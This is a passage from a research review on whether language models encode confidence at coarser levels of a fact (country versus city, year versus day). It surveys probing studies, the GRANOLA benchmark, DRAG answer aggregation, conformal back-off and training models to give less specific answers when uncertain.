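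For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the samples often did not include the correct answer.

*K* depends only on the ranking of answers, so a model can get a perfect *K* even if no answer scores high. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both acceptable answers above all the incorrect ones, for a *K* of 1, but rated neither as likely to be correct, scoring "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "Volvo" at 0.08. The more specific answer scored higher, although a bus made by Volvo Buses is also made by Volvo in the broad sense. This shows that a probe can rank answers well and still violate entailment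 monotonicity, though one example proves little and "Volvo" could also mean the car maker.

Cheang and colleagues are more sceptical. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the prompt. They measured this by blocking attention to the name and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Saying that Obama was born in Chicago would be a typical associated error. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

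Detecting the unassociated errors was easy and detecting the associated ones was hard:

| Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refusals after training to refuse this kind of error | 33% | 82% |

The team concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how the team sorted the errors, because the associated group was selected for depending heavily on the subject's name. When the model was trained to refuse using unassociated errors, it also refused about 30% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

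The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gekhman and colleagues ranked different answers to the same question. The name is equally familiar in all of them, so familiarity cannot explain the ranking. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, where familiarity is a strong clue to correctness. When they looked only at associated errors, which made familiarity much less informative, the probe still did better than chance. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about correctness beyond familiarity, but not enough to detect errors reliably.

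How much this information adds depends on the comparison. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers from just 50 questions. Using this direction to choose answers beat choosing the most probable answer, their only comparison, by up to 32 percentage points on factual multiple-choice tests. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking the model whether an answer is true always worked better than using the answer's probability, so the direction's advantage over what a model can express is probably smaller. When the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, choosing among them with the direction lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%.

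Hidden states add less when they are compared with stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several signals from a model's output and then added its hidden states. Adding them raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task the gain was under 0.005, but the output signals were already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with simple features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 points at most, which is within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure items. The paper also explains that refusal should be easier to read from hidden states because the model must encode its decision to refuse, while it need not represent whether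 an answer is true, since that depends on the world.

Only one of these comparisons involves different levels of a hierarchy. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics for places more accurately than the language model's own answers did. This usually also worked for smaller areas when the training data came only from larger ones. But these estimates do not show how sure the language model is about a region or the country that contains it.

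### Probing two levels of the same fact

The closest experiment so far examines both familiarity and the specificity of the answer. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) gave Pythia models prompts about real people, companies and products, then the same prompts with invented names. A linear probe at the name distinguished real names from invented ones, usually with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters. A second probe, placed just before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be specific or generic. The models favored specific answers whether or not the name was real.

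Srinivas and colleagues count an answer as specific if it names something, so the second probe does not quite measure taxonomic level. "Victoria" is specific and "a region in Australia" is generic, but "Australia" would seem to be specific too. The model also uses the hidden state just before an answer to predict the next word, so the probe may only detect whether that word will be a name or something like "a" or "his". Neither probe predicts whether the model would get the town or the country right.

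No published experiment seems to have trained probes on correctness at two levels of the same fact. Existing datasets also tend to leave out the most useful cases. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right. Gekhman and colleagues left questions about related facts for future work, such as whether a model that knows the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. Cheang and colleagues would count "Chicago" as wrong for Obama's birthplace, although it is in the right country. If many associated errors get the country right, the resemblance between their hidden states and those of correct answers may partly reflect real knowledge.

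The missing experiment could work as follows:

1. Ask a model for the birth city of several thousand people and, in separate prompts, for their birth country. Require an answer each time and mark it right or wrong.
2. Put the name at the start of every prompt, before the question. The hidden state at the name is then identical for both questions.
3. Train one probe on that hidden state to predict whether the model gets the city right, and another to predict whether it gets the country right.
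4. Test both probes on people left out of the training.

If the hidden state contains information only about how familiar a person is to the model, the two probes will rank people in nearly the same order, though the country probe will give higher probabilities overall. If it contains separate information about each level, the country probe should still predict whose country the model gets right among people with the same city probe score.

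The country probe could succeed by detecting names that give away the country, since a Polish name makes Poland an easy guess even for a model that has no information about the person. Comparing people from the same country whose names are equally typical of it would reduce this problem. The experiment should also repeat the probes at the end of the prompt, in case the model represents its certainty only after processing the question.

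Finally, steering could show whether the model uses the difference between the levels. Researchers would take the part of the country probe's direction that is orthogonal to the city probe's direction and add it to the hidden state. If the model uses separate signals, it should name the country more often while still refusing to name the city. If its refusals change equally for both questions, it is probably using a single signal. Gemma 4 12B would suit this test because it already refuses some questions and responds strongly to steering along a familiarity direction.

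## What models get right at a coarser level

Nobody seems to have probed models for two levels of the same fact, so the best evidence on partial knowledge comes from models' answers. A model that gets the town wrong may still know the country, but most tests of factual knowledge would miss this because they accept only the most specific answer. If the reference answer is the Barbican Centre, for example, "London" counts as wrong, although the Barbican is in London.

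### Marking answers at several levels

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a test called GRANOLA ("granularity of labels") that gives credit for correct but coarser answers. They took an existing set of questions with templates like "Where was [X] born?" and had Google's PaLM 2-L write coarser versions of each correct answer, using short descriptions from Wikidata. The test has 12,452 questions about 16 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, each with about three correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". For the author of *The Adding Machine*, they are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright".

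The test compares a model's answer with this list and finds the most specific entry that matches, at position *i*. The answer then gets two scores:

accuracy = 1 if any entry matches, and 0 otherwise

informativeness = *e*^(−λ(*i* − 1)) if any entry matches, and 0 otherwise

The constant λ sets how quickly the informativeness score falls as answers get coarser. With λ = 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37, though all three count as accurate.

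The positions are not levels of a fixed taxonomy, because the number of steps PaLM included varied by question. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) put the positions on a scale from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest) and found that England appears 487 times, with an average position of 3.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. This inconsistency affects informativeness more than accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether there is a match.

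A model could also get a perfect accuracy score by giving answers as vague as possible, such as that a person was born on Earth or that a book's author is a writer. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if it could be given with the name in the question blanked out. They told PaLM to stop before reaching such answers, and they deleted any that appeared on a fixed list, such as "person" and "university". When they checked 124 questions by hand, all the answers were true, but 6% were still trivial, such as "a music label" when the question asked for a music label.

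Without this exclusion, the test would mostly measure whether a model understands the question. A model could pass it using only the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, which raise all answers of the right type whatever the subject. Ellinger and Groh later compared four newer models with a baseline that always gave a generic answer such as "an author". They ranked any correct answer above any wrong one, and the baseline won more often than it lost against every model.

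### Combining several sampled answers

In December 2023, Yona's team asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three are wrong, since the correct date is 1 December 1958, but they agree on the right year. The team's method, decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), turns this kind of agreement into an answer:

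1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. Give the answers to a language model and ask for the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them.
3. Return that answer, or "I don't know" if the answers have nothing meaningful in common.

For Bils, the result is 1958. For the birthplaces Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, it is Germany.

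The team tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They marked each set of answers twice, first against the most specific answer only and then against the whole list. With standard decoding, in which the model gives its most probable answer, accuracy was only about 5 points higher on the second marking. The models nearly always gave a specific answer, and GRANOLA gives no credit for a correct broader answer that a wrong specific one implies. If the correct answers are Munich and Germany, "Berlin" is marked wrong even though Berlin is in Germany. With DRAG, accuracy was nearly 20 points higher on the second marking.

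Those 20 points are the difference between two ways of marking the same DRAG answers, so they overstate how much DRAG improves on standard decoding. These are approximate figures for the smaller PaLM 2 model, with the first row calculated from the others:

| | Standard decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the most specific level | 45% | 37% |
| Correct at a coarser level | 5% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | – | 7% |
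| Wrong | 50% | 36% |

DRAG raised the share of correct answers from about 50% to 57%, but it also made some correct specific answers vaguer. Yona and colleagues report that average informativeness improved too. Given these figures, that improvement is possible only if a coarser answer is worth at least about half as much as a specific one.

Yona and colleagues grouped the questions by how many page views the entity had on Wikipedia. For the larger PaLM 2 model with DRAG, accuracy at the most specific level fell steeply as entities became rarer, but accuracy flattened out when a correct answer at any level counted. They conclude that models have coarser knowledge of rare entities rather than none.

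Newer models still tend to be too specific. Ellinger and Groh found that shortening Ministral 3 3B's dates to just the year would raise their accuracy from 38% to 75%, though DRAG itself had mixed results on the four models they tested. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognizing which facts they know.

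### Adding up probabilities over a hierarchy

A model's output probabilities also show whether its doubts stay within one category. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, place a model's possible answers in a hierarchy made by people and give each category the total probability of everything below it, like the sums over German towns in the composer example. They then measure the model's uncertainty at each level by its entropy:

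*H* = −Σ *v* log *v*

where the *v* are the probabilities of the categories at that level. Entropy is zero if one category has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The drop in entropy from one level to the next shows how much of the model's doubt lies within categories.

Suppose an image classifier divides its probability 60/20/20 between three species of tree. The entropy is 0.95 at the level of species and zero at the level of "tree". If the split is instead between a tree, an elephant and a mushroom, moving up a level doesn't reduce the entropy.

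Boggust and colleagues tried this on a small classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty. This is unlikely to be chance, since two random classes are in the same group only 4% of the time. However, most mistakes crossed group boundaries. The model settled on a single class or group for nearly half of all images, but those images accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. It also confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which look alike but belong to different groups. The model seems to confuse classes that look alike, which matches the taxonomy when those classes share a group.

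The team also tested five older language models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) on occupations and places, using WordNet as the hierarchy. In one case, a model identified the composer Push Button as a photographer, but assigned all of its probability to kinds of artist. Such cases were not typical. The most probable wrong answer had a higher probability than every correct answer, specific or general, in roughly 73% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the task. This is a strict test, because it compares a few correct words with many wrong ones and does not add up probabilities within categories.

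Both methods get the broader category from outside the model's original answer. Boggust and colleagues take it from WordNet, and DRAG gets it through a separate request to a language model, which must have learned that Bonn is in Germany. The results therefore show how a model's answers are distributed, but not whether the model represents "artist" or "Germany" as a category while it answers.

### Stored knowledge or clustered guesses

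A model's guesses can also fall within one category because of a name alone. Given an unfamiliar but German-sounding name, a model might guess Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and DRAG would return "Germany". That answer would often be right, even if the model had no stored fact about the person.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, raised early on the problem that a model can answer correctly by guessing from a name. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla, and questions about people whose names BERT associated with the right answer. BERT's accuracy fell from 29% to 20%.

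GRANOLA excludes trivial answers, which one could guess without the name, but this doesn't solve the problem because it keeps answers that one could guess from the name. Yona, Aharoni and Geva acknowledge that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, and that coarser answers are easier to guess.

A study of nationality suggests how large this effect could be. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) tested several methods of predicting a person's nationality from their name alone, with 99 nationalities in 14 regions. One method was a support vector machine that used only the sequences of letters in names. It was trained on other people's names, so it had no information about the individuals in the test. It got the nationality right for 48% of them and the region right for 67%, a gain of about 20 points at the coarser level, as much as in the DRAG experiment.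 A gain of that size is therefore possible without knowledge of the individual, though the tasks differ too much to conclude that guessing explains DRAG's whole gain.

Language models' guesses cluster in the same way. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step and chose the wrong nationality, its choice was still from the right region 43% of the time, compared with about 9% for random errors. Some of this may be real knowledge, because the names belong to real people the model could have recognized.

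Guessing would also explain the result for rare entities. A model can infer as much about origins from an obscure person's name as from a famous person's, so its accuracy on countries should level off even if its knowledge of individuals runs out. The flat curve could therefore come from either coarse knowledge or educated guesses.

Inoshita also asked for the region directly, which is close to the missing comparison between direct and implied answers. GPT-4.1 mini got the region right 70% of the time when asked directly, while its answers about nationality implied the right region 83% of the time. If the model had a reliable internal variable for region, its direct answers should have been at least as accurate. But the study grouped nationalities into regions unusually, with only one in Northern Europe, so some direct answers may have been marked wrong for following the ordinary definitions.

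A model can answer consistently and still be guessing. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about invented people. In thousands of cases, a model gave the same plausible answer to at least five wordings of a question, even though there was no fact to recall. They also examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. For 510 of these, the model had probably relied on a shortcut such as the sound of a name.

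Shortcuts and recall look different inside the models. Saynova and colleagues corrupted the hidden states at the name, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. For recalled facts, the effect was strongest in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name. Shortcuts and guesses showed no such peak. A small classifier trained on these patterns distinguished recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Researchers could apply this test to people for whom a model gets only the country right. If the pattern resembled recall, that would suggest the model has stored something about the person. It would not be conclusive, because the recalled facts were about well-known subjects and the shortcuts about invented ones, so the patterns may partly reflect familiarity.

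A simpler control would be to run DRAG on invented names too. Srinivas and colleagues have already produced names matched to real people by background, so an Australian cyclist gets an Australian-sounding substitute. If a model's answers agree on Australia as often for the substitutes as for the real Australians, the agreement comes from the names. If they agree on it more often for the real Australians, the model must have some information about those people. Even then, it may not have stored the country itself, because weak associations with several Australian towns would have the same effect.

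Correct years are harder to explain as guesses, because a person's name is weak evidence of when they were born. The Bils example is a single illustrative case, and GRANOLA has no questions about dates, but the large gain Ellinger and Groh found for Ministral suggests that models often know the year but not the day. However, a full date includes the year, whereas "Munich" does not include "Germany". A model can learn "1958" from texts that give only the year and then add a wrong day and month, without representing the year as a more general category. So although dates provide the best evidence of coarse knowledge, they are the least useful for telling whether a model has a taxonomy.

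## Giving a more general answer instead of guessing or refusing

If a model can reliably give the year of someone's birth but not the day, it should give only the year. Several groups have built systems that do this, some by rewriting the model's answer afterwards and others by training the model to answer at the right level of detail. All of these systems need some measure of how well supported an answer is at each level, so they also bear on whether models have a separate degree of certainty for each one.

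### From refusing to choosing a level

The simplest way to handle uncertainty is abstention, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low. A system gives each answer *y* a confidence score κ(*y*) and answers only if

κ(*y*) > θ

where θ is a threshold. Risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong, and coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Raising θ lowers coverage and, if the scores are any good, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every value of θ gives a curve. The area under this curve measures how well the system trades one for the other, and a smaller area is better.

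Back-off applies the threshold at every level and gives the most specific answer that passes. In the earlier example of three composers, the most probable town had a probability of 0.30 for each composer. With θ = 0.7, a system that must either name a town or abstain would abstain on all three questions. With back-off, it would answer "Germany" for composer A (0.80) and "Europe" for B (0.75) and C (0.90).

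A system can reach a general answer in two ways, which can give different results. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the system's best guess for composer C is Munich. If it makes that guess more general, it will pass over Germany (0.30) and stop at Europe. If it adds up the probabilities of all the towns in each country, it can answer "France" (0.60), which is more informative.

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so it can add up the probabilities of the dog breeds and answer "dog" when it is unsure about "golden retriever". A language model writing a biography has no such list, so the system has to generate more general versions of each claim and score each version.

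### Selective Abstraction

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces a method for long answers called Selective Abstraction. The same language model carries out every stage:

1. It writes an answer to the prompt.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims, each with one piece of information about one thing, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland".
3. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100. For each claim below the threshold θ, it writes a series of more general versions ("born in Poland", "born in Europe") and scores those too. The system keeps the most specific version that scores above θ, or drops the claim if none does.
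4. It combines the selected claims into a new text.

The average biography contained about 50 claims, each in four or five versions. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from one version to the next by hand and found that 96% were valid, meaning that the new version was more general than the previous one and followed from it.

To calculate risk, an automated fact-checker looked for support for each claim in Wikipedia. Coverage needed a new definition, because a general claim keeps part of the original information. The team measured the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

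*I* = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore gets an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the information. Coverage is the total information in the new text divided by the total in the original. The counts are rough, and when a person independently estimated 100 of the scores, only half of the Wikidata scores were within 0.05 of those estimates.

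The team tested five models on 183 biography requests from FactScore and 76 questions on other subjects from LongFact. The main baseline deleted every claim below the threshold. Compared with this baseline, Selective Abstraction reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% on FactScore and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on FactScore, where the area fell from 0.116 to 0.075.

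Selective Abstraction had a smaller advantage over a method that rewrites each doubtful claim once, without producing a series of versions. Its area was 7% smaller on FactScore and 8% smaller on LongFact, and it did very slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. This suggests that softening doubtful claims instead of deleting them matters more than using an ordered series of levels.

One published example shows what the method can and cannot do. The model gpt-oss-20b wrote that the film director George Cukor was born on 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota. He was actually born in New York in July 1899. With θ = 75 the claim became "in the 1890s in St. Paul", which gave the right decade but kept the wrong city. This version also still gave his date of death as 11 August 1993, ten years too late, because the model was confident about it. With θ = 98 only the decade of birth remained, and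 the text ended by saying that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life. Risk was down from 70% to 17%, but coverage was only 18%.

### Whether the rising confidence comes from the model

In Selective Abstraction, models give more general claims higher confidence scores, largely because the prompt tells them to. It shows the model the original claim and its score, tells it to use that score as a starting point, and says that a more general statement should get a higher one. Goren and colleagues designed the prompt this way to keep the scores for different versions of a claim consistent.

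This is sensible engineering, but it means the order of the scores is not evidence of coherent beliefs. A model with no information about where Cukor was born could follow the instruction by adding ten points at each step. Freedman and Toni found violations of monotonicity, which suggests that the order would often be wrong if the model scored each version in a separate prompt.

The size of each increase could still be informative. It should be large when the model is uncertain only about the town and small when it is also uncertain about the country. The published accuracy figures do not isolate this effect. For gpt-oss-120b on FactScore, a true claim got a higher score than a false one 74% of the time, both among the original claims and among all versions together. But general claims are true more often, so a score that rose by the same amount with every step would also do better than chance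 among all versions together. A stricter test would compare only versions at the same level of generality whose original claims had the same score.

The team also tried scoring claims by the average log-probability of their tokens, which involves no instruction about generality. This score was worse at separating true claims from false ones, but Selective Abstraction still beat deletion by 27% on gpt-oss-120b, about the same as the 26% with stated confidence. The benefit of back-off therefore does not depend on the coherence that the prompt supplies. It also does not require the model to know anything special about each level, since it may come simply from general claims being easier to get right.

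### Guarantees and what they assume

A model's stated confidence can be far off, so a threshold of 75 does not mean that 75% of the claims will be true. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses examples with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to back-off.

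They associate each answer with the set of all statements that imply it. For "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set includes "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky". An answer is correct exactly when the full truth is in its set, and making the answer more general enlarges the set. If α is the acceptable error rate, the procedure is:

1. For each of *n* questions with known answers, produce a series of answers that become less specific and end by claiming nothing.
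2. Record the threshold *r* from which every answer in the series is correct.
3. Sort the *n* values of *r* and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold for new questions.

With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value of *r*. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its *r* is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 questions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the answer is correct.

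The proof assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Calibrating on famous composers and then asking about obscure ones would break this assumption. A person or program must also be able to judge whether the truth implies a given answer. The guarantee holds only on average, so a system with a 10% error rate overall could be wrong about 2% of famous people and 40% of obscure ones.

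The proof does not assume that the model's confidence scores are accurate or coherent. Even if the scores were useless, the procedure would still reach its target by making the answers so vague that they contained almost no information. Meeting the guarantee is therefore no evidence that the model represents certainty at different levels, though the amount of information the answers keep could be evidence.

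In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 split its answers into smaller claims, then removed the least certain ones instead of making them more general. This could raise the share of fully correct answers on FactScore from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that this method treats a text as factual if each of its claims is factual. That is reasonable for a biography but less so for a mathematical argument, where deleting one step can leave the next without support.

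Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make single answers less specific. They sample many answers from a model and group those with the same meaning. They start with the largest group, then add the others in order of how close they are to it in meaning. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more frequent. At each stage, a language model writes a claim that covers the groups included so far and excludes the others.

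The levels in this method come from the model's guesses instead of a fixed taxonomy. Because a language model writes each claim, a later claim might not be strictly more general than an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a statistical procedure that tests each setting separately and does not require errors to fall steadily. They report that a seven-billion-parameter model became more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. They counted less specific answers as correct, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the smaller model knew more.

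Goren and colleagues offer a similar rule for choosing θ in Selective Abstraction. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is true, then set θ high enough to meet that threshold for the desired share of claims. In repeated tests, the average risk was close to the target. Their proof assumes that individual claims are exchangeable, which is doubtful because claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together. When they calibrated on LongFact and tested on FactScore, the trade-off was worse, but risk stayed near the target.

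### Back-off based on evidence

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that can check their claims against web searches or documents. The system splits a draft into claims and writes a less specific version of each. A separate scorer then estimates how well the evidence supports each version. The system keeps the original claim if its score passes one threshold, uses the less specific version if that version's score passes a second threshold, and otherwise omits the claim.

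The team chose the two thresholds on separate examples. They considered only pairs for which a conservative estimate of the share of unsupported claims was below 10%, and took the pair with the highest utility. To calculate utility, they scored a supported claim as 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, an omitted claim as 0, and an unsupported claim as −1. They note that this is not a full conformal guarantee, because they used the same examples to compare thresholds and to check the 10% limit.

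The main test used 2,280 LongFact prompts and drafts from GPT-5.4 with a total of 11,705 claims:

| Method | Claims kept | Share supported | Utility per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Refusing whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Deleting claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back-off, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back-off, chosen thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
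| Back-off with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Refusing whole answers did worst because it threw away many good claims along with a few bad ones. Back-off beat deletion by only 0.011. Huang and colleagues also report how much detail each method kept. These figures imply that, with the chosen thresholds, back-off used the coarser version for only about 260 of the 11,085 claims. Even with perfect knowledge of which claims were supported, the coarser version would rescue only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims.

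So back-off adds little when the draft is already 92% supported and each claim has only one coarser version. Selective Abstraction had more room to improve because it started from answers with more errors and could move claims up several levels. The two methods' scores also measure different things. Huang's scorer compares a claim with a document, so its scores don't measure what GPT-5.4 knows.

### Training a model to choose the level

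All these methods edit an answer after the model has written it. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to answer at the right level. They used the 20 answers they had already collected for each question about the births and deaths of 1,640 well-known people. The training target was the most specific date or place that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. They put it into sentences adapted from the model's own answers. If the answers had no date or place in common at any level, the target was "I don't know".

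If the samples for the three composers matched their probabilities, the target for A would be Germany, with 16 answers, and the target for C would be Europe, with 18. For B, only 15 answers would be in Europe, so the target would be "I don't know".

The targets depend on agreement among the model's answers, not on whether they are true, so training does not correct an error that a model makes consistently. For example, the chemist Harold Urey, who is in the test set, was born in 1893. Before training, all 20 of Gemma 4 31B's answers put his birth in 1898, and after training it still answered "1898".

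Ellinger and Groh built a second, much smaller set of targets by testing whether the model recognized correct answers. For questions about founders, performers and similar facts, they took the correct answers from GRANOLA, the test with answers at several levels. They compared the probability the model gave each correct answer with the probabilities it gave 20 wrong answers at the same level. The model passed a level only if the correct answer was more probable than all 20 in each of three wordings of the question. Starting from the most general level, they used the most specific answer before the first failure as the target.

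This recognition test comes close to measuring certainty separately at each level, because the model must choose the general answer without help from the specific one. But the procedure discards every case where a model fails the most general level, including any where it would have passed a more specific one, which would show whether its certainty is incoherent. The test also produced only 69 to 85 targets per model, most of them at the most general level.

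### Scoring the trade-off

To score the answers, Ellinger and Groh measure how much a correct answer at level ℓ reduces uncertainty:

*G*(ℓ) = log(Ω₀/Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω₀/Ω\*)

Ω₀ is the number of possibilities before the answer, Ω(ℓ) the number left after it, and Ω\* the number left after the most specific answer. For dates, they start from a period of 1,000 years. A correct day then scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. For places, a city scores 1, a region 0.80, a country 0.51 and a continent 0.18. The utility of an answer is

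*U* = *G*(ℓ) if it is correct, 0 if the model gives no answer, and −1 if it is wrong

If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected utility is *p* · *G*(ℓ) − (1 − *p*). Naming a city is therefore better than saying nothing if *p* is above 50%, but *p* must be above 66% for a country and 85% for a continent. For the three composers, the training rule happens to select the answers with the highest expected utility. But the rule requires 80% agreement at every level, so a continent with 80% agreement would become a target even though its expected utility is slightly negative.

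The team tested four models on people left out of training. One comparison was with DRAG, the method that combines several sampled answers into one. Another was with cutting all of a model's answers off at one fixed level, such as the year. They chose this level afterwards to give the best possible score on the test questions, which makes it a demanding comparison. If training had only made a model vaguer across the board, it could not beat the best fixed level. The table gives the average utility, multiplied by 100:

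| Model and subject | Before training | DRAG | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −19.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
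| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

The three smaller models beat the best fixed level on both subjects, although the difference was statistically clear in only three of the six cases. DRAG did better than training in four of the eight rows, but it needs 20 samples per question, while a trained model needs only one.

Some of the gains come from refusing more often rather than from choosing a better level. Ministral's accuracy on places fell from 44% to 32%, but its utility rose because it made fewer errors. When Ellinger and Groh removed the penalty for wrong answers, training lowered the scores of all four models on places. The results on dates are better evidence of back-off, since LFM, Ministral and Gemma improved on dates even without the penalty.

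The team also trained LFM on its own ordinary answers, rewritten in the same style but at their original level. This slightly lowered its scores, so the gains came from the targets and not just from further training.

### Whether coarser answers track confidence

A model that has learned to give more general answers should do so mainly when it is unsure. Ellinger and Groh tested this on three sets of questions beyond dates and places: GRANOLA questions on types of fact left out of training, short factual questions, and questions about common misconceptions. They measured confidence before training as the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, then compared the least confident quarter of answers with the most confident quarter.

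On all three question sets, all four models were more likely to give a coarser answer where their confidence had been low. The size of the effect varied widely. As judged by a language model, the odds of a coarser answer were 11 times as high at low confidence for Qwen on the GRANOLA questions, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on the short factual ones. When the team adjusted for any initial differences in length or detail between low-confidence answers and the rest, the effect remained statistically clear in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on the questions about misconceptions.

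The models have therefore learned to link their confidence to how specific their answers should be. This doesn't require a separate confidence estimate for each taxonomic level, since a graded familiarity signal could have the same effect.

### Where the training fails

After training, the accuracy of Gemma, the largest of the four models, rose from 25% to 36% on the new GRANOLA questions, but its answers got worse about three times as often as they got better by the team's ranking. The ranking puts a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the answer got worse, Gemma had declined to answer before training and answered wrongly afterward.

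The training data may explain this. Gemma's answers about famous people usually agreed, so only 105 of its 4,339 targets on dates and places were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Gemma may have learned from this to answer nearly every question. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the fixed requirement of 80% agreement may have contributed, but they did not retrain the models with other values.

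After training, generic answers such as "an author" also still won 48% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the model, while the models' own answers won 32% to 34%. A generic answer is never wrong, so it wins whenever the model makes a mistake or abstains. Training raised the models' share of wins, from 7% to 33% for LFM, but for most of these questions, no model gave an answer that was both correct and more informative than the question itself.

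### Training towards more detail

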